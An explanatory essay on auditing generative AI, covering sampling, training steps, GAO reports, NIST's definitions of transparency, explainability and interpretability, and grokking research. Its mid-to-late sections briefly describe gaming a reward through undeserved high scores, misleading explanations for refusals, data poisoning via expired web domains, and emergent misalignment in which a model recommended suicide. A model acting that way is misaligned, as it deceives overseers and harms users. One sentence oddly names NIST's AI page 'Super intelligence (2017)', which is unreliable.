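# Why the development of generative AI models is hard to audit, and what explainability and interpretability can show

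## What an audit of a generative model has to establish

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces new text, images, audio or code when a user asks for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, reports that almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems, the chatbots and assistants that run on such models. When an output bears on a loan, a diagnosis or a benefit claim, somebody will ask whether the system works as its maker claims and why it produced that output. Auditors already handle similar questions about company accounts and food supply chains. An audit is a check by someone independent of the builders, against stated criteria and on evidence that others can examine. Generative models are hard to audit because their behaviour comes from a very large number of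 small automatic adjustments, and no document or line of code explains why a model answers as it does.

### From probabilities to a "decision"

A language model, the kind of generative model that produces text, uses the text so far to assign a probability to every word-piece that could come next. Software then draws one of these word-pieces, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Suppose a bank gives a generative model a loan application and asks for a one-word verdict. The model might assign a probability of 0.62 to "refuse", 0.31 to "approve" and 0.07 to all other answers combined. The verdict is a single draw from that distribution. If the bank submits the same application a hundred times, it should expect about 62 refusals, 31 approvals and 7 other answers. Two applicants with identical applications would get different answers slightly more than half the time.

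The draw also depends on a setting outside the model, the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results so they add up to 1, which lowers the chance of approval from 0.31 to about 0.20. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable word, so the bank refuses everyone with this profile. An auditor who sees only the word "refuse" cannot tell whether its probability was 0.62 or 0.99.

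The randomness is the easier part of the problem, because a bank that runs its own model can log the probabilities, the temperature and the random number behind each draw. Those records don't explain why the model gave "refuse" a probability of 0.62 rather than 0.2.

That figure comes from the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers it combines with the input text to calculate the probabilities. Smaller models have millions of parameters and the largest have hundreds of billions or more, according to *Generative AI Technologies and Their Commercial Applications*, a June 2024 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), a nonpartisan agency that works for Congress.

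An algorithm sets the model's parameters during training, and no one enters them by hand. The algorithm feeds text to the model, compares its prediction with the word-piece that actually followed, and adjusts the parameters so that the right word-piece becomes slightly more probable next time. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model that continues text plausibly but does not yet work well as an assistant.

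In post-training, developers train the base model further on worked examples, on human judgements about which answers are better, and on automatic rewards for tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they typically alternate between these techniques and tests until the scores meet their specification. Developers therefore specify what the model should do, but nobody writes down the mechanism that makes it pass the tests.

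### A requirement without a line of code

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside scrutiny of the companies with the most capable models. It describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and gives assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. It distinguishes two activities within an audit, verification and evaluation. Verification confirms a particular claim, such as the amount of computing power a company reports having used in training. Evaluation measures or characterises a system or an organisation, whether or not anyone has made a claim about it.

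An auditor needs criteria. GAO's AI accountability framework for federal agencies covers governance, the quality and representativeness of data, performance against the programme's objectives, and monitoring over time. Governance largely concerns people and paperwork, and an auditor can check it much as in any other organisation. To check the other three, the auditor has to know what went into the model and what the model will do.

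Auditors are used to conventional software. Suppose a bank refuses any applicant whose debt repayments exceed 40 percent of income. In an ordinary program, a programmer has written a line that makes this comparison. The auditor finds the line, checks that the threshold is 40 percent, runs test cases at 39 and 41 percent, and looks up in the version history who last changed the rule and who approved the change. Large old systems are rarely this tidy, and the search may take weeks, but the rule is still written somewhere in the code.

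If the bank replaces that program with a language model, the auditor can ask for the training code, but it only describes how to adjust numbers and contains nothing about loans. The auditor can also ask for the parameters, which are an enormous file of unlabeled numbers. The bank may also place a written instruction in front of every application, and the 40 percent rule may well appear there in plain English. This instruction enters the model as more input text and shifts the probabilities of its outputs, but it doesn't enforce the rule as a line of code would, so the model may still approve an applicant at 45 percent some of the time.

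The remaining option is to test the system by running thousands of applications through it and counting the outcomes. This is good evidence, often the best available, but it covers only the cases somebody thought to try. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well in tests before release and worse in real conditions, and it notes inconsistent outputs even for identical inputs. Test results also become outdated because companies keep changing the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate on the day of the assessment may mislead within days or weeks.

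### The development process and the single output

"Auditing the model" can mean two rather different jobs.

One kind of audit examines the development process. The auditor asks what data the company collected and what it filtered out, who ranked the answers in post-training and under what guidelines, which tests the model failed, and who approved the release despite those failures. The evidence comes from records, systems and people. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to much of this evidence, including model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. They also want the audit to cover the whole company, because a dangerous model can do harm without reaching the public, and because an auditor who examines one component in isolation may draw the wrong conclusion about the rest.

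The auditor's other job is to account for a single output. A refused applicant wants to know what happened to their application, how the system reached its answer, and why, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats as separate questions. To answer them, the auditor needs the exact input, the settings, the version of the model and some account of the computation. The auditor also has to establish whether the model produced the refusal, because a separate filter may have blocked the model's answer before the applicant saw it. The public uses systems, in which developers combine one or more models with filters, web access and other software. For example, ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-5 is a model inside it.

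Documenting how a model was trained and explaining its decisions are separate tasks, and success at one does not ensure success at the other. A company can keep excellent training records and still be unable to explain why it refused a particular application. A convincing explanation of that refusal, if someone could produce one, would not show whether the company had screened its training data.

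The proposal by Brundage and colleagues is mostly about the process and sets out four assurance levels. The lowest corresponds to the best of current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The upper two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Even an auditor who reached the highest level would not necessarily know why the model behaves as it does, because an honest company may not know either.

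### Who cannot see into the black box

People often call these models black boxes, meaning that their inputs and outputs are visible but what happens in between is not. The term doesn't specify who can't see inside, or why. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity. Burrell was writing about software that classifies and ranks, such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, but the distinction applies almost unchanged to generative models.

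Sometimes a company or a state knows the answer and withholds it. The remedy is to disclose it or, where publication would do damage, to give confidential access to an auditor who then publishes conclusions. Brundage and colleagues favour confidential access for much of the material. They accept that many details are legitimately secret, both to protect intellectual property and because some would help people defeat a system's safeguards.

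Sometimes the material is available but the reader lacks the training to understand it. A judge who cannot read code, for example, gains nothing from receiving a company's training code. More disclosure achieves little in such cases, whereas specialist staff, technical education and documents in plainer language do help. These cost money, but it is clear how to provide them. An auditing organisation that lacks some of the necessary skills can bring in others who have them.

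The remaining opacity comes from how machine learning works and the scale at which people apply it. Nobody, including the engineers who trained the model, understands the computation well enough to explain why it gave a particular result. A court order or better education doesn't remove this opacity. Researchers need to find out what the parameters do, and until they succeed, organisations should be cautious about where they use the models and rely heavily on testing.

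Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, help to distinguish these obstacles. Many experts are free to examine the parameters, but they still cannot read off the reason for an answer as they could from a line of code. The same model can also have training data that its developer keeps private, so it can be open, secret and beyond anyone's understanding in different respects.

Confusing these has practical consequences. A law that compelled companies to publish their parameters would address secrecy but not the problem of scale. Companies can also use the confusion as an excuse. If an auditor asks for a list of data sources and the company replies that nobody really understands these models, the reply is true but doesn't answer the request, because the company collected the data and knows, or could find out, where it came from.

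### What GAO found

In October 2024, GAO published the second report in its series, *Generative AI Training, Development, and Deployment Considerations*. Congress had asked it to describe, among other things, how commercial developers collect and use training data, but the developers it met gave no detail about their datasets beyond the high-level information already in their published documents. Many said the data consist of information publicly available on the internet, which narrows down the sources very little. The developers treated the data as proprietary, and their documents did not explain how they curate (select, clean and filter) the data to comply with their own policies on trust, privacy and safety. Without detailed information, GAO wrote, "we cannot evaluate the efficacy of those processes". An expert told GAO that disclosure about training data had become worse over time.

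A competent reviewer could have assessed the filtering rules without solving any deep problem of machine learning, because the rules are documents and code that people wrote. The rules matter because training data can be poisoned. In the same report, GAO describes how an attacker can plant material in the data to change how a model behaves, sometimes just by buying expired web domains from which a known dataset draws. An outsider who cannot see the curation process cannot judge whether it would catch such an attack. GAO also recorded other safety practices that developers described, such as benchmark tests and attempts by the developers' own experts to break their models. It did not evaluate how well these practices work, so their inclusion in the report is not an endorsement.

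GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) covers the environmental and human effects of generative AI. In a passage on safety quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, GAO wrote that the systems "largely remain 'black boxes,'" and that even their designers do not fully understand how they generate outputs. Developers and users therefore have a limited ability to foresee safety problems and can only deal with them as they come up. GAO cited another cause, the lack of information on data provenance, meaning where the training data came from. Companies often report on how a system behaves but tend to give little information about its training data, which hinders independent research.

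GAO groups the designers' lack of understanding and the missing provenance of training data together as a black box, but Burrell's distinction separates them. Designers lack understanding because of the models' scale, so a subpoena would not fix the problem. Provenance is missing mostly because of secrecy, which the companies could reduce whenever they chose. The missing provenance also seems to make the models harder to understand, since anyone trying to work out why a model behaves oddly would want to start with its training data.

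In a passage that appears in 404 Media's *Even the U.S. Government Says AI Requires Massive Amounts of Water*, GAO also wrote that if a generative system does harm, the difficulty of identifying who is accountable would probably compound it. GAO attributed that difficulty to the black-box character of the systems. In the loan example, the old program's version history shows who wrote the faulty rule. With the model, the fault might lie in the pre-training data, the judgements of the people who ranked answers, the bank's written instruction or the temperature setting, and four different organisations may be responsible for these. Each can blame the others, and nobody has the evidence to settle the dispute. GAO also cautioned that internal testing and independent external review may be "insufficient, costly, and time-consuming".

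The accountability problem may be more tractable than that passage suggests. A legislature can make the bank answerable for every refusal it issues, whether or not anyone can explain the model, much as an employer is answerable for an employee's mistakes at work whether or not anyone knows what the employee was thinking. That would settle who is liable, but the applicant would still have no reason for the refusal, and the bank could not tell whether the next applicant will be refused on the same ground.

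## NIST's distinction between transparency, explainability and interpretability

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the third chapter of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, separates "what happened" from "how" and "why". The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. The distinction is useful in an audit because different people hold the evidence for each answer.

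For example, a rental agency might use a language model to screen tenants. One applicant is 24, earns $4,500 a month, wants a flat at $1,500 a month and has always lived with her parents. The model recommends refusal and adds, "The applicant has no rental history." That is true, but it may not be why the model recommended refusal.

### The definitions in section 3.5

In section 3.5 of the framework, NIST describes explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". In the previous section, NIST defines transparency as the extent to which people who interact with an AI system can get information about it and its outputs, whether or not they know they are doing so.

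According to NIST, transparency can show "what happened" in the system, explainability can show "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability can show "why" the system made it "and its meaning or context to the user". NIST says that the three characteristics are distinct and support each other.

NIST also proposes that an organisation can address a lack of explainability by describing how the system functions, in terms that suit the listener's role, knowledge and skill. It can address a lack of interpretability by communicating why the system made a particular prediction or recommendation. NIST takes its definitions of accuracy, reliability, robustness and safety from international standards, but uses its own wording for explainability and interpretability and refers the reader to two of its earlier reports.

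In section 3.5, NIST assumes that people perceive risks in an AI system because they cannot make sense of its output or put it in context. This is sometimes true, but if the rental model marks down applicants with foreign surnames, those applicants face a real risk, and a clearer account of the refusal would only confirm it.

These definitions may change. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the opening part of the framework, now carries a notice that a revision is in progress. According to the notice, the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Section 3.5 mentions none of these. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's main web page on the subject, also describes version 1.0 as under revision but still offers it for download. NIST's general page on AI, now titled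 *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the framework after an update on 30 September 2026. The 2023 wording therefore still appears to be the one to use.

### Mechanism and gist

The distinction comes from psychology. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), one of the two reports NIST refers to, argues that explanations and interpretations are different in a person's mind. An explanation describes the process that generated an output. It is usually detailed and technical, and it stays the same for every audience. An interpretation gives a person the "gist", a simple representation that captures the distinctions they need to make a decision. It relates the output to the system's purpose and to the person's goals and values.

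His shortest example is a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's internal program detected an irregular flow of fuel. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

NIST's distinction between explainability and interpretability draws on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of memory and decision-making. According to the theory, people form several representations of the same information at once, from a word-for-word record to a rough gist, and prefer to base decisions on the roughest one that still makes a meaningful distinction. They form the gist separately, not by condensing the detailed record. If that is right, an organisation can't produce an interpretation simply by shortening an explanation, and more technical detail won't necessarily help a listener understand the result.

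In Broniatowski's medical example, a system estimates a 5 to 10 percent chance that a patient's throat infection is bacterial and recommends no antibiotics. The explanation lists the symptoms, their weights, and the sum that produces the estimate. The interpretation gives the gist, which is that antibiotics almost certainly won't help, may have unpleasant side effects, and harm other people by encouraging resistance when prescribed needlessly. A patient can act on this gist. But an experienced doctor may still prescribe antibiotics if the patient is especially prone to bacterial infection, because the chance is not zero, which describing it as "virtually nil" hides.

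Broniatowski also uses a rental application, and his version involves a much simpler system than a language model. It is a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each fact about the applicant by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability. With invented numbers the whole explanation fits on a few lines. Let *h* be the applicant's years of rental history and *r* her income divided by the rent. The score is

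*z* = −2 + 0.6*h* + 0.5*r*

and the estimated probability that she will be a successful tenant is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The system recommends refusal whenever *p* is below 0.5. The applicant has *h* = 0 and *r* = 3, so *z* is −0.5 and *p* is about 0.38. With one year of rental history, *z* would be 0.1 and *p* about 0.52, and the system would recommend acceptance.

Those lines describe the mechanism completely, and anyone with a calculator can check them. They also support the interpretation. On Broniatowski's account, the gist for the applicant is that she looks like a risk because she has no record of paying rent, and that she can fix this by building one. She doesn't need to know what a coefficient is, and the algorithm can stay the same.

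The interpretation in this example is trustworthy because the mechanism is visible and confirms it. Broniatowski notes that deep neural networks, which include language models, are harder to analyze this way. A language model can produce the same sentence about rental history even when nobody has an equation to check it against.

### What, how and why in the rental case

For the language model, a record of what happened might show that on 3 March the agency's software sent the application form, two bank statements, an employer's letter and the agency's written instruction to a named version of the model, with the temperature set to zero. It could also show that the model returned "Refuse" and the sentence about rental history, that no filter changed the output, and that an employee confirmed the refusal eleven minutes later without opening the bank statements.

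Auditors, courts and the agency's complaints staff need this record. The applicant needs at least part of it, since she may notice that one of the bank statements belongs to somebody else. Broniatowski points to reporting on loan and rental applications that failed because companies had cleaned, recorded or transferred the data badly. In such a case, knowing what happened settles the complaint without any study of the model. The evidence comes from logs, ideally one kept by the agency and another by the model's supplier, so that an auditor can compare them. The auditor can also run the stored input through the same version of the model and check whether it produces the same output.

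An explanation of how the model reached its decision would describe the computation. Anyone with the model's parameters can already list every multiplication and addition that turned the application into a probability for the word "Refuse". That list would be exact, but it would run to billions of steps, too many for anyone to read. A useful explanation would be far shorter, for example, that the empty field for previous landlords set off a pattern of internal activity that also appears when documents are missing, that this pattern raised the probability of "Refuse" from 0.35 to 0.80, and that the employer's letter had almost no effect.

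The supplier's engineers need this answer to correct a fault. An auditor also needs it if they suspect that the model treats a field left blank in good faith as a sign of concealment, because that fault would affect many other applicants. To support the answer, researchers would have to interfere with the alleged pattern and show that the probability of refusal changes as they predicted, both in this application and in similar ones.

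An answer to "why" might tell the applicant, "We turned down your application because you have no rental history. We use a record of past payments as evidence that a tenant will pay on time. If a guarantor signs with you, you can apply again." The applicant needs this answer to decide what to do next. The employee who must confirm or overrule the recommendation also needs it, as does a regulator checking whether the agency refuses people on lawful grounds.

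An auditor could collect several kinds of evidence that bear on those three sentences without examining the model, because the evidence is about the agency and its tenants. The agency's written policy should show that it uses rental history. Its records of arrears should show that tenants without a history fall behind more often. An employee should be able to confirm that a guarantor changes the outcome. But the opening sentence contains the word "because", so it is true only if the lack of a rental history affected what the model did. Even a sound policy and good figures on arrears cannot establish that. An auditor would need evidence about the computation, or at least an experiment in which the agency resubmits the application with a rental history added.

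In the United States, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, quoted by Broniatowski, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit and to describe accurately "the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that used a scoring formula could identify those factors from its coefficients. If the lender used a language model instead, it could easily give a sensible reason for every refusal, but it would still have to find out whether that reason had affected the decision.

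### Explanations that are clear and false

NIST's other 2021 report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues), deals with this gap. It proposes that an explainable system should satisfy four principles, which it names explanation, meaningful, explanation accuracy and knowledge limits.

In NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the explanation principle requires a system to supply some evidence or reason for its outputs or processes. This definition is deliberately broad and sets no standard of quality. The meaningful principle requires that the intended audience can understand the explanation. The paper acknowledges that a system could meet both requirements with an invented story. Only the explanation accuracy principle requires the explanation to correctly reflect the reason for the output or the process behind it.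 The paper compares this with what other writers call the faithfulness of an explanation.

The rental model's sentence about rental history is a meaningful explanation in this sense. But if the model actually based its refusal on the district where the applicant's parents live, the explanation would mislead her. She would believe the stated reason, rent a room elsewhere for a year, apply again from her parents' address and be refused again. An explanation in technical jargon would have done her less harm because she would have ignored it.

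Phillips and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. The model may give a false reason for refusing an applicant who would have fallen into arrears, or a true reason for refusing one who would have paid on time. False reasons for good decisions are probably the hardest to catch, since no missed payment or successful appeal prompts anyone to look. In 2021 researchers had standard measures of decision accuracy but were still developing measures of explanation accuracy.

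Accuracy is also a matter of degree. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who describes a new finding in full to a colleague, in outline to an undergraduate and in a sentence or two to her parents. The shorter versions leave things out but are not false. But suppose the rental model gave most weight to the missing history and a little to the applicant's surname. "No rental history" would then be accurate about the main factor but omit the detail that matters to a discrimination lawyer. How much an explanation may leave out therefore depends on who will rely on it and for what, and the principles allow for this without setting a threshold.

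In the 2021 report, Phillips and colleagues sorted explanations by how much interaction they allow, from a fixed statement to an exchange in which the system asks clarifying questions and suggests new lines of inquiry. They knew of no system that could hold such an exchange, but any chatbot now can. The refused applicant can ask what counts as rental history, whether student accommodation would do, and what a guarantor is, and get answers at whatever level she likes. These answers make the explanation much more meaningful to her, but they don't by themselves make it more accurate, because the model produces its account of the refusal in the same way as any other text, by predicting likely words.

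The knowledge-limits principle concerns cases that a system should not decide. A bird classifier given a photograph of an apple should report that it found no bird. If the photograph shows a blurred bird, it should report that the image is too poor to identify the species. The rental model would need to hand an application over to an employee when, for example, the bank statements are in a language it handles badly or the scan is illegible. A high probability for the word "Refuse" does not show that the application falls within the system's competence. Phillips and colleagues found little work on how to evaluate whether algorithms can detect cases beyond their limits, and they left this principle out of their survey of tests.

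Phillips and colleagues also applied the four principles to people. They found that people readily explain their decisions, but that their explanations are largely unreliable accounts of what went on in their minds. As people become expert, more of the process becomes automatic and harder for them to put into words. Jurors also often misunderstand the explanations that forensic scientists give them. So when an employee refuses a tenant and blames the missing rental history, that explanation may be no more faithful than the model's. Phillips and colleagues leave open whether machines should meet a higher standard than people. One argument for a higher standard is that an employee might handle a few hundred applications in a year, whereas a single model could screen every application to a national chain, with the same hidden fault in each.

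### Where development records belong

Phillips and colleagues allow for explanations of a "process" as well as of a single output. The process includes the procedures, design and workflow behind a system, along with documentation, information about the data used to develop it, and related knowledge. They also count a model card, a short standard document about a model, as a form of explanation.

In the later framework, NIST puts the same material under transparency. This covers design decisions, training data, the training and structure of the model, its intended uses, and who decided to deploy the system, how and when. NIST adds that people often need transparency to obtain redress for a wrong or harmful output. It also warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair.

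The 2023 arrangement seems better for audits. Auditors of the development process need to know what happened, and people who kept records can tell them. The gaps GAO found in developers' accounts of their data filtering were therefore failures of transparency. NIST is now seeking to standardise part of this record-keeping. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that NIST has published a first draft of guidance and templates for public-facing documentation.

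The boundary is less clear for training data. Under transparency, NIST also recommends that organisations keep track of where training data came from and support the "attribution of the AI system's decisions to subsets of training data". Records can show where the data came from, but they can't show which examples caused a decision. The agency's supplier could list every rental guide and landlords' forum in its training data without knowing whether any of them contributed to the refusal.

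### Cause, justification and meaning

The weakest part of the scheme is the word "why", because it is ambiguous. If the applicant asks why the model refused her, she may want to know the cause, which is that some feature of her application raised the probability of "Refuse". She may want a justification, which is that people without a payment record are a greater risk and the agency's policy permits it to refuse them. Or she may want to know what the refusal means for her, which is that she must find a guarantor or look elsewhere.

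Someone can have one of these answers without the others. If the model responded to her surname, an investigator may discover the cause, but the decision has no justification. If the model responded to her parents' district and the agency has a reasonable policy on rental history, the agency can offer that policy as a justification even though it had nothing to do with the result. And she may learn both the true cause and a sound justification and still not know what to do next.

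NIST uses interpretability in different senses within a few lines. It defines the term by reference to meaning. The remedy it proposes for interpretability problems is to describe why the system made a particular recommendation, which most naturally calls for a cause or a justification. The section's closing sentence joins "why" to "meaning or context" as though one answer would cover both.

Broniatowski's account has the same ambiguity. He writes that an interpretation is justified relative to the system's purpose, which makes it a kind of justification. His driver, however, learns only that the car needs a mechanic, which is advice. If the driver asked why the light was on, most people would cite the irregular flow of fuel, which Broniatowski counts as an explanation. He himself writes of "the explanation for why a particular classification decision was made" in a passage about mechanisms.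 In the rental example, the missing history appears on both sides of the distinction, first as the gist for the applicant and later as the causal explanation that a human landlord might give.

Broniatowski offers a way to make "how" and "why" more precise, based on the work of Jens Rasmussen. Rasmussen studied engineers responsible for complex systems such as nuclear power plants and found that they think about a system at several levels, from its physical parts up to its purpose. Broniatowski applies these levels to software that recommends loans. At the bottom, workstations and storage units carry out the computation that implements a neural network. The network determines a credit score, which is used to make the recommendation. At any level, the level below explains how something is done and the level above explains why. For example, the system arrives at a credit score by running the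 network, and it needs the score to recommend a loan.

On this account, what the two words mean depends on the level at which the speaker is working, which explains much of the confusion. An engineer who studies the network's inner parts can reasonably ask why a certain pattern of activity is there, but that question is only one level above the arithmetic and several levels below anything that would interest a tenant.

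NIST's distinction fits a power plant better than a language model. The plant's designers installed each valve for a purpose and recorded it in the drawings. Nobody assigned purposes to the parts of a trained network, so a researcher's statement of what a pattern is for is a hypothesis. Interpretability is also hard to apply because NIST ties it to a system's "designed functional purposes", and the developer of a general-purpose model did not design it to screen tenants. The rental agency gave it that purpose in a written instruction. The developer may be able to tell an auditor something about the mechanism, but only the agency can say what a refusal is supposed to achieve and whether the grounds for it are acceptable.

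### Other uses of the same terms

Many researchers do not follow NIST's usage. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues for simple models in high-stakes decisions, uses "interpretable" and "explainable" to describe models. As Broniatowski quotes her, an interpretable model is one whose builders have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject, for example that a cause precedes its effect. In her usage, an explainable model is a second model built afterwards to account for a black box. The rental formula with its three numbers is therefore interpretable for Rudin, while in NIST's terms those numbers are an explanation, which may mean nothing to the applicant.

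Transparency also has a competing definition. According to Phillips and colleagues, Zachary Lipton calls an explanation transparent when it reflects to some degree how a system came to its output. He contrasts this with post-hoc interpretability, which may be useful without showing precisely how the model works. Lipton's transparency is close to NIST's explainability. Leilani Gilpin and her co-authors, whom Broniatowski also cites, link explanation to "why" rather than "how". They consider an explanation good when people "can no longer keep asking why" after hearing it.

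| What the rental agency might offer | NIST's vocabulary | Other vocabularies |
|---|---|---|
| The three numbers in the scoring formula | Explanation | Interpretable model (Rudin) |
| A simple formula fitted afterwards to imitate the language model | Explanation, if it proves accurate | Explainable model (Rudin) |
| An account of the language model's internal computation | Explanation | Transparency (Lipton); mechanistic interpretability (the research field) |
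| A log of the input, settings and model version | Transparency | No special term |
| Advice to apply again with a guarantor | Interpretation | No special term |

The name of the research field in the table, mechanistic interpretability, seems inconsistent with NIST's definitions. The field studies a model's internal computation, and NIST would call a description of that mechanism an explanation. The name follows common usage in machine learning. A literature review that Broniatowski cites found that people in machine learning use "interpretable" more than "explainable" and treat the two as closely related. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim's widely used definition of interpretability is "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", which covers both of NIST's categories. A researcher who turns unlabeled numbers into something a colleague can understand has achieved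 interpretability by that definition.

Another reason, Broniatowski suggests, is that the people who build these systems can make sense of technical detail, so the output already means something to them. For an engineer repairing a model, a description of the faulty mechanism may well be the gist, since it tells her what to do next, just as "irregular fuel flow" is all the interpretation a mechanic needs. Problems arise when someone uses the engineer's vocabulary at a tenancy hearing and the judge takes "interpretability research" to mean that somebody can tell the tenant why she was refused.

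NIST's distinction is still useful. Broniatowski expected separate definitions to allow separate standards, so that one requirement could address the technical design and another the system's purpose. An auditor can then ask the supplier for evidence about the mechanism and the rental agency for evidence about its grounds, and neither can meet its duty by pointing to the other's documents. Some experiments also support the distinction. In preliminary results that Broniatowski cites, a leading explanation tool did not make people's decisions more accurate, whereas a more accurate AI system did. In another experiment, people who could see a simple model with few inputs predicted no better than others, and they may have become worse at correcting the model's mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. These are early findings on small tasks, but they are evidence against the idea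 that users will understand a decision once they have seen enough of the mechanism.

No definition NIST has published removes the ambiguity of "why". An auditor can deal with it by asking the agency whether it offers each reason as a cause or a justification. If the agency says the missing rental history is only its justification for the refusal, the auditor can check the policy and the arrears figures, but if it says the missing history caused the refusal, the auditor has to test the model.

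## How repeated training steps produce behaviour that nobody specified

Suppose the auditor tests the rental model and finds that an empty rental history raises the probability of "Refuse". The supplier's engineers did not write that rule and can't name anyone who did. The tendency came from training, which repeats one short calculation an enormous number of times.

### One training step

A training step starts with a prediction. The text so far might read "The tenant paid the rent on", and the next word is "time". The model gives "time" a probability of 0.2. The software measures the error, or loss, usually as minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Here the loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.61. If the probability had been 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11.

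Next, the software computes the gradient. For each parameter, this is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly and all the others stayed the same. A gradient of 0.8 means that raising the parameter by 0.001 would raise the loss by about 0.0008. Because a lower loss is better, the software moves the parameter the other way:

*new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient*

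The learning rate, which developers choose, controls the size of the adjustment. If the old weight is 0.50, the learning rate 0.1 and the gradient 0.8, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.42. Real learning rates are usually much smaller. At 0.00001, a common rate for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset), the same gradient would move the weight only from 0.50 to 0.499992.

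In practice, the software averages the gradient over a batch of many examples before it adjusts the weights. Some examples push a given weight up and others push it down, so the adjustment reflects their combined effect. Most developers also use a rule that takes earlier gradients into account, but the principle is the same.

A model with 70 billion parameters that trains for a million steps goes through 7 × 10^16 of these changes. Reading them at one per second would take more than two billion years. Each change is ordinary arithmetic, and an engineer with complete records and identical randomness could in principle recompute any of them. But the only justification for each change is that it should slightly lower the loss on that batch, so no change comes with a reason for treating tenants without a rental history as a risk.

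### Each stage starts from what the last one left

Pre-training applies this rule to general text, and post-training applies it again to other material, often with a different measure of success. In supervised fine-tuning, which uses worked examples, the software typically computes the loss only on the answers. In preference training, developers often train a second model to predict which answer people would choose, then adjust the main model so that its answers get higher scores from the second model.

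In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the software makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The training material therefore depends on the model's current parameters. If an early attempt uses a trick that earns an undeserved high score, later batches will contain more attempts that use it, and further steps will strengthen it. An auditor who examined the dataset before the run would not have found the trick, because the model had not yet generated it.

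Since each stage begins with the parameters the last one produced, the same training can affect two models differently. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers in two versions of the company's o3-mini model, one with safety training and one without. The version without safety training became substantially more likely to give malicious or illegal advice. When they instead fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on examples of bad answers, earlier safety training made no meaningful difference. They suspect the starting model matters more when it generates its own training data.

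Researchers found a previously unknown fault in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained, for internal use, to answer every request. The model sometimes recommended suicide to users without any prompting. The training that made it so compliant probably caused the fault, and fine-tuning it on harmless human-written text made the fault worse. An auditor who asked who introduced this behaviour, and when, would have to name at least two training stages, and the engineers in charge had not asked for it in either.

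Developers choose the data, the objective (the quantity that training tries to lower or raise), the rewards, the learning rate and when to stop. An auditor can ask who made each of these decisions and when. But developers don't choose the internal mechanism by which the model improves on the objective. If, in the training examples, every tenant with arrears and no other tenant left the "previous landlord" field blank, a model could fit the examples by responding to either the arrears or the blank field. To find out which, the developers would have to test an application with a blank field and no arrears.

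During a training run, engineers usually monitor the loss on the training data, the loss on examples held back from training, and a few test scores. Experiments on small networks and commercial models have shown that a model can change a great deal in ways these measurements don't reveal.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial datasets such as tables of arithmetic. At first, a network fitted its training examples but did no better than chance on the rest. As training continued, sometimes long after the network had memorised the examples, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to 100 percent. An engineer who stopped the run when the training loss levelled off would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

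A year later, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such networks. They studied modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as the hours on a clock do, so that on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. They found that the network represents numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by rotation. On the clock, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. The sum is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network performs the rotation with trigonometric identities such as

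cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

Once they knew the network's method, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was present at each point in training. They found three phases, in which the network first memorised the examples, then gradually built the rotation mechanism, and finally lost the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal computation, reports that the mechanism grew during the long plateau before the sudden jump, when accuracy on unseen examples was still poor.

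Later work has explained why the network changes method. Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours a mechanism that gets the right answers with smaller weights. As the review recounts, Varma and colleagues (2023) treated grokking as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a general one. They correctly predicted that a network could also return to memorising or reach only partial success on unseen examples. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. According to the review, they did this by controlling the size of the initial weights.

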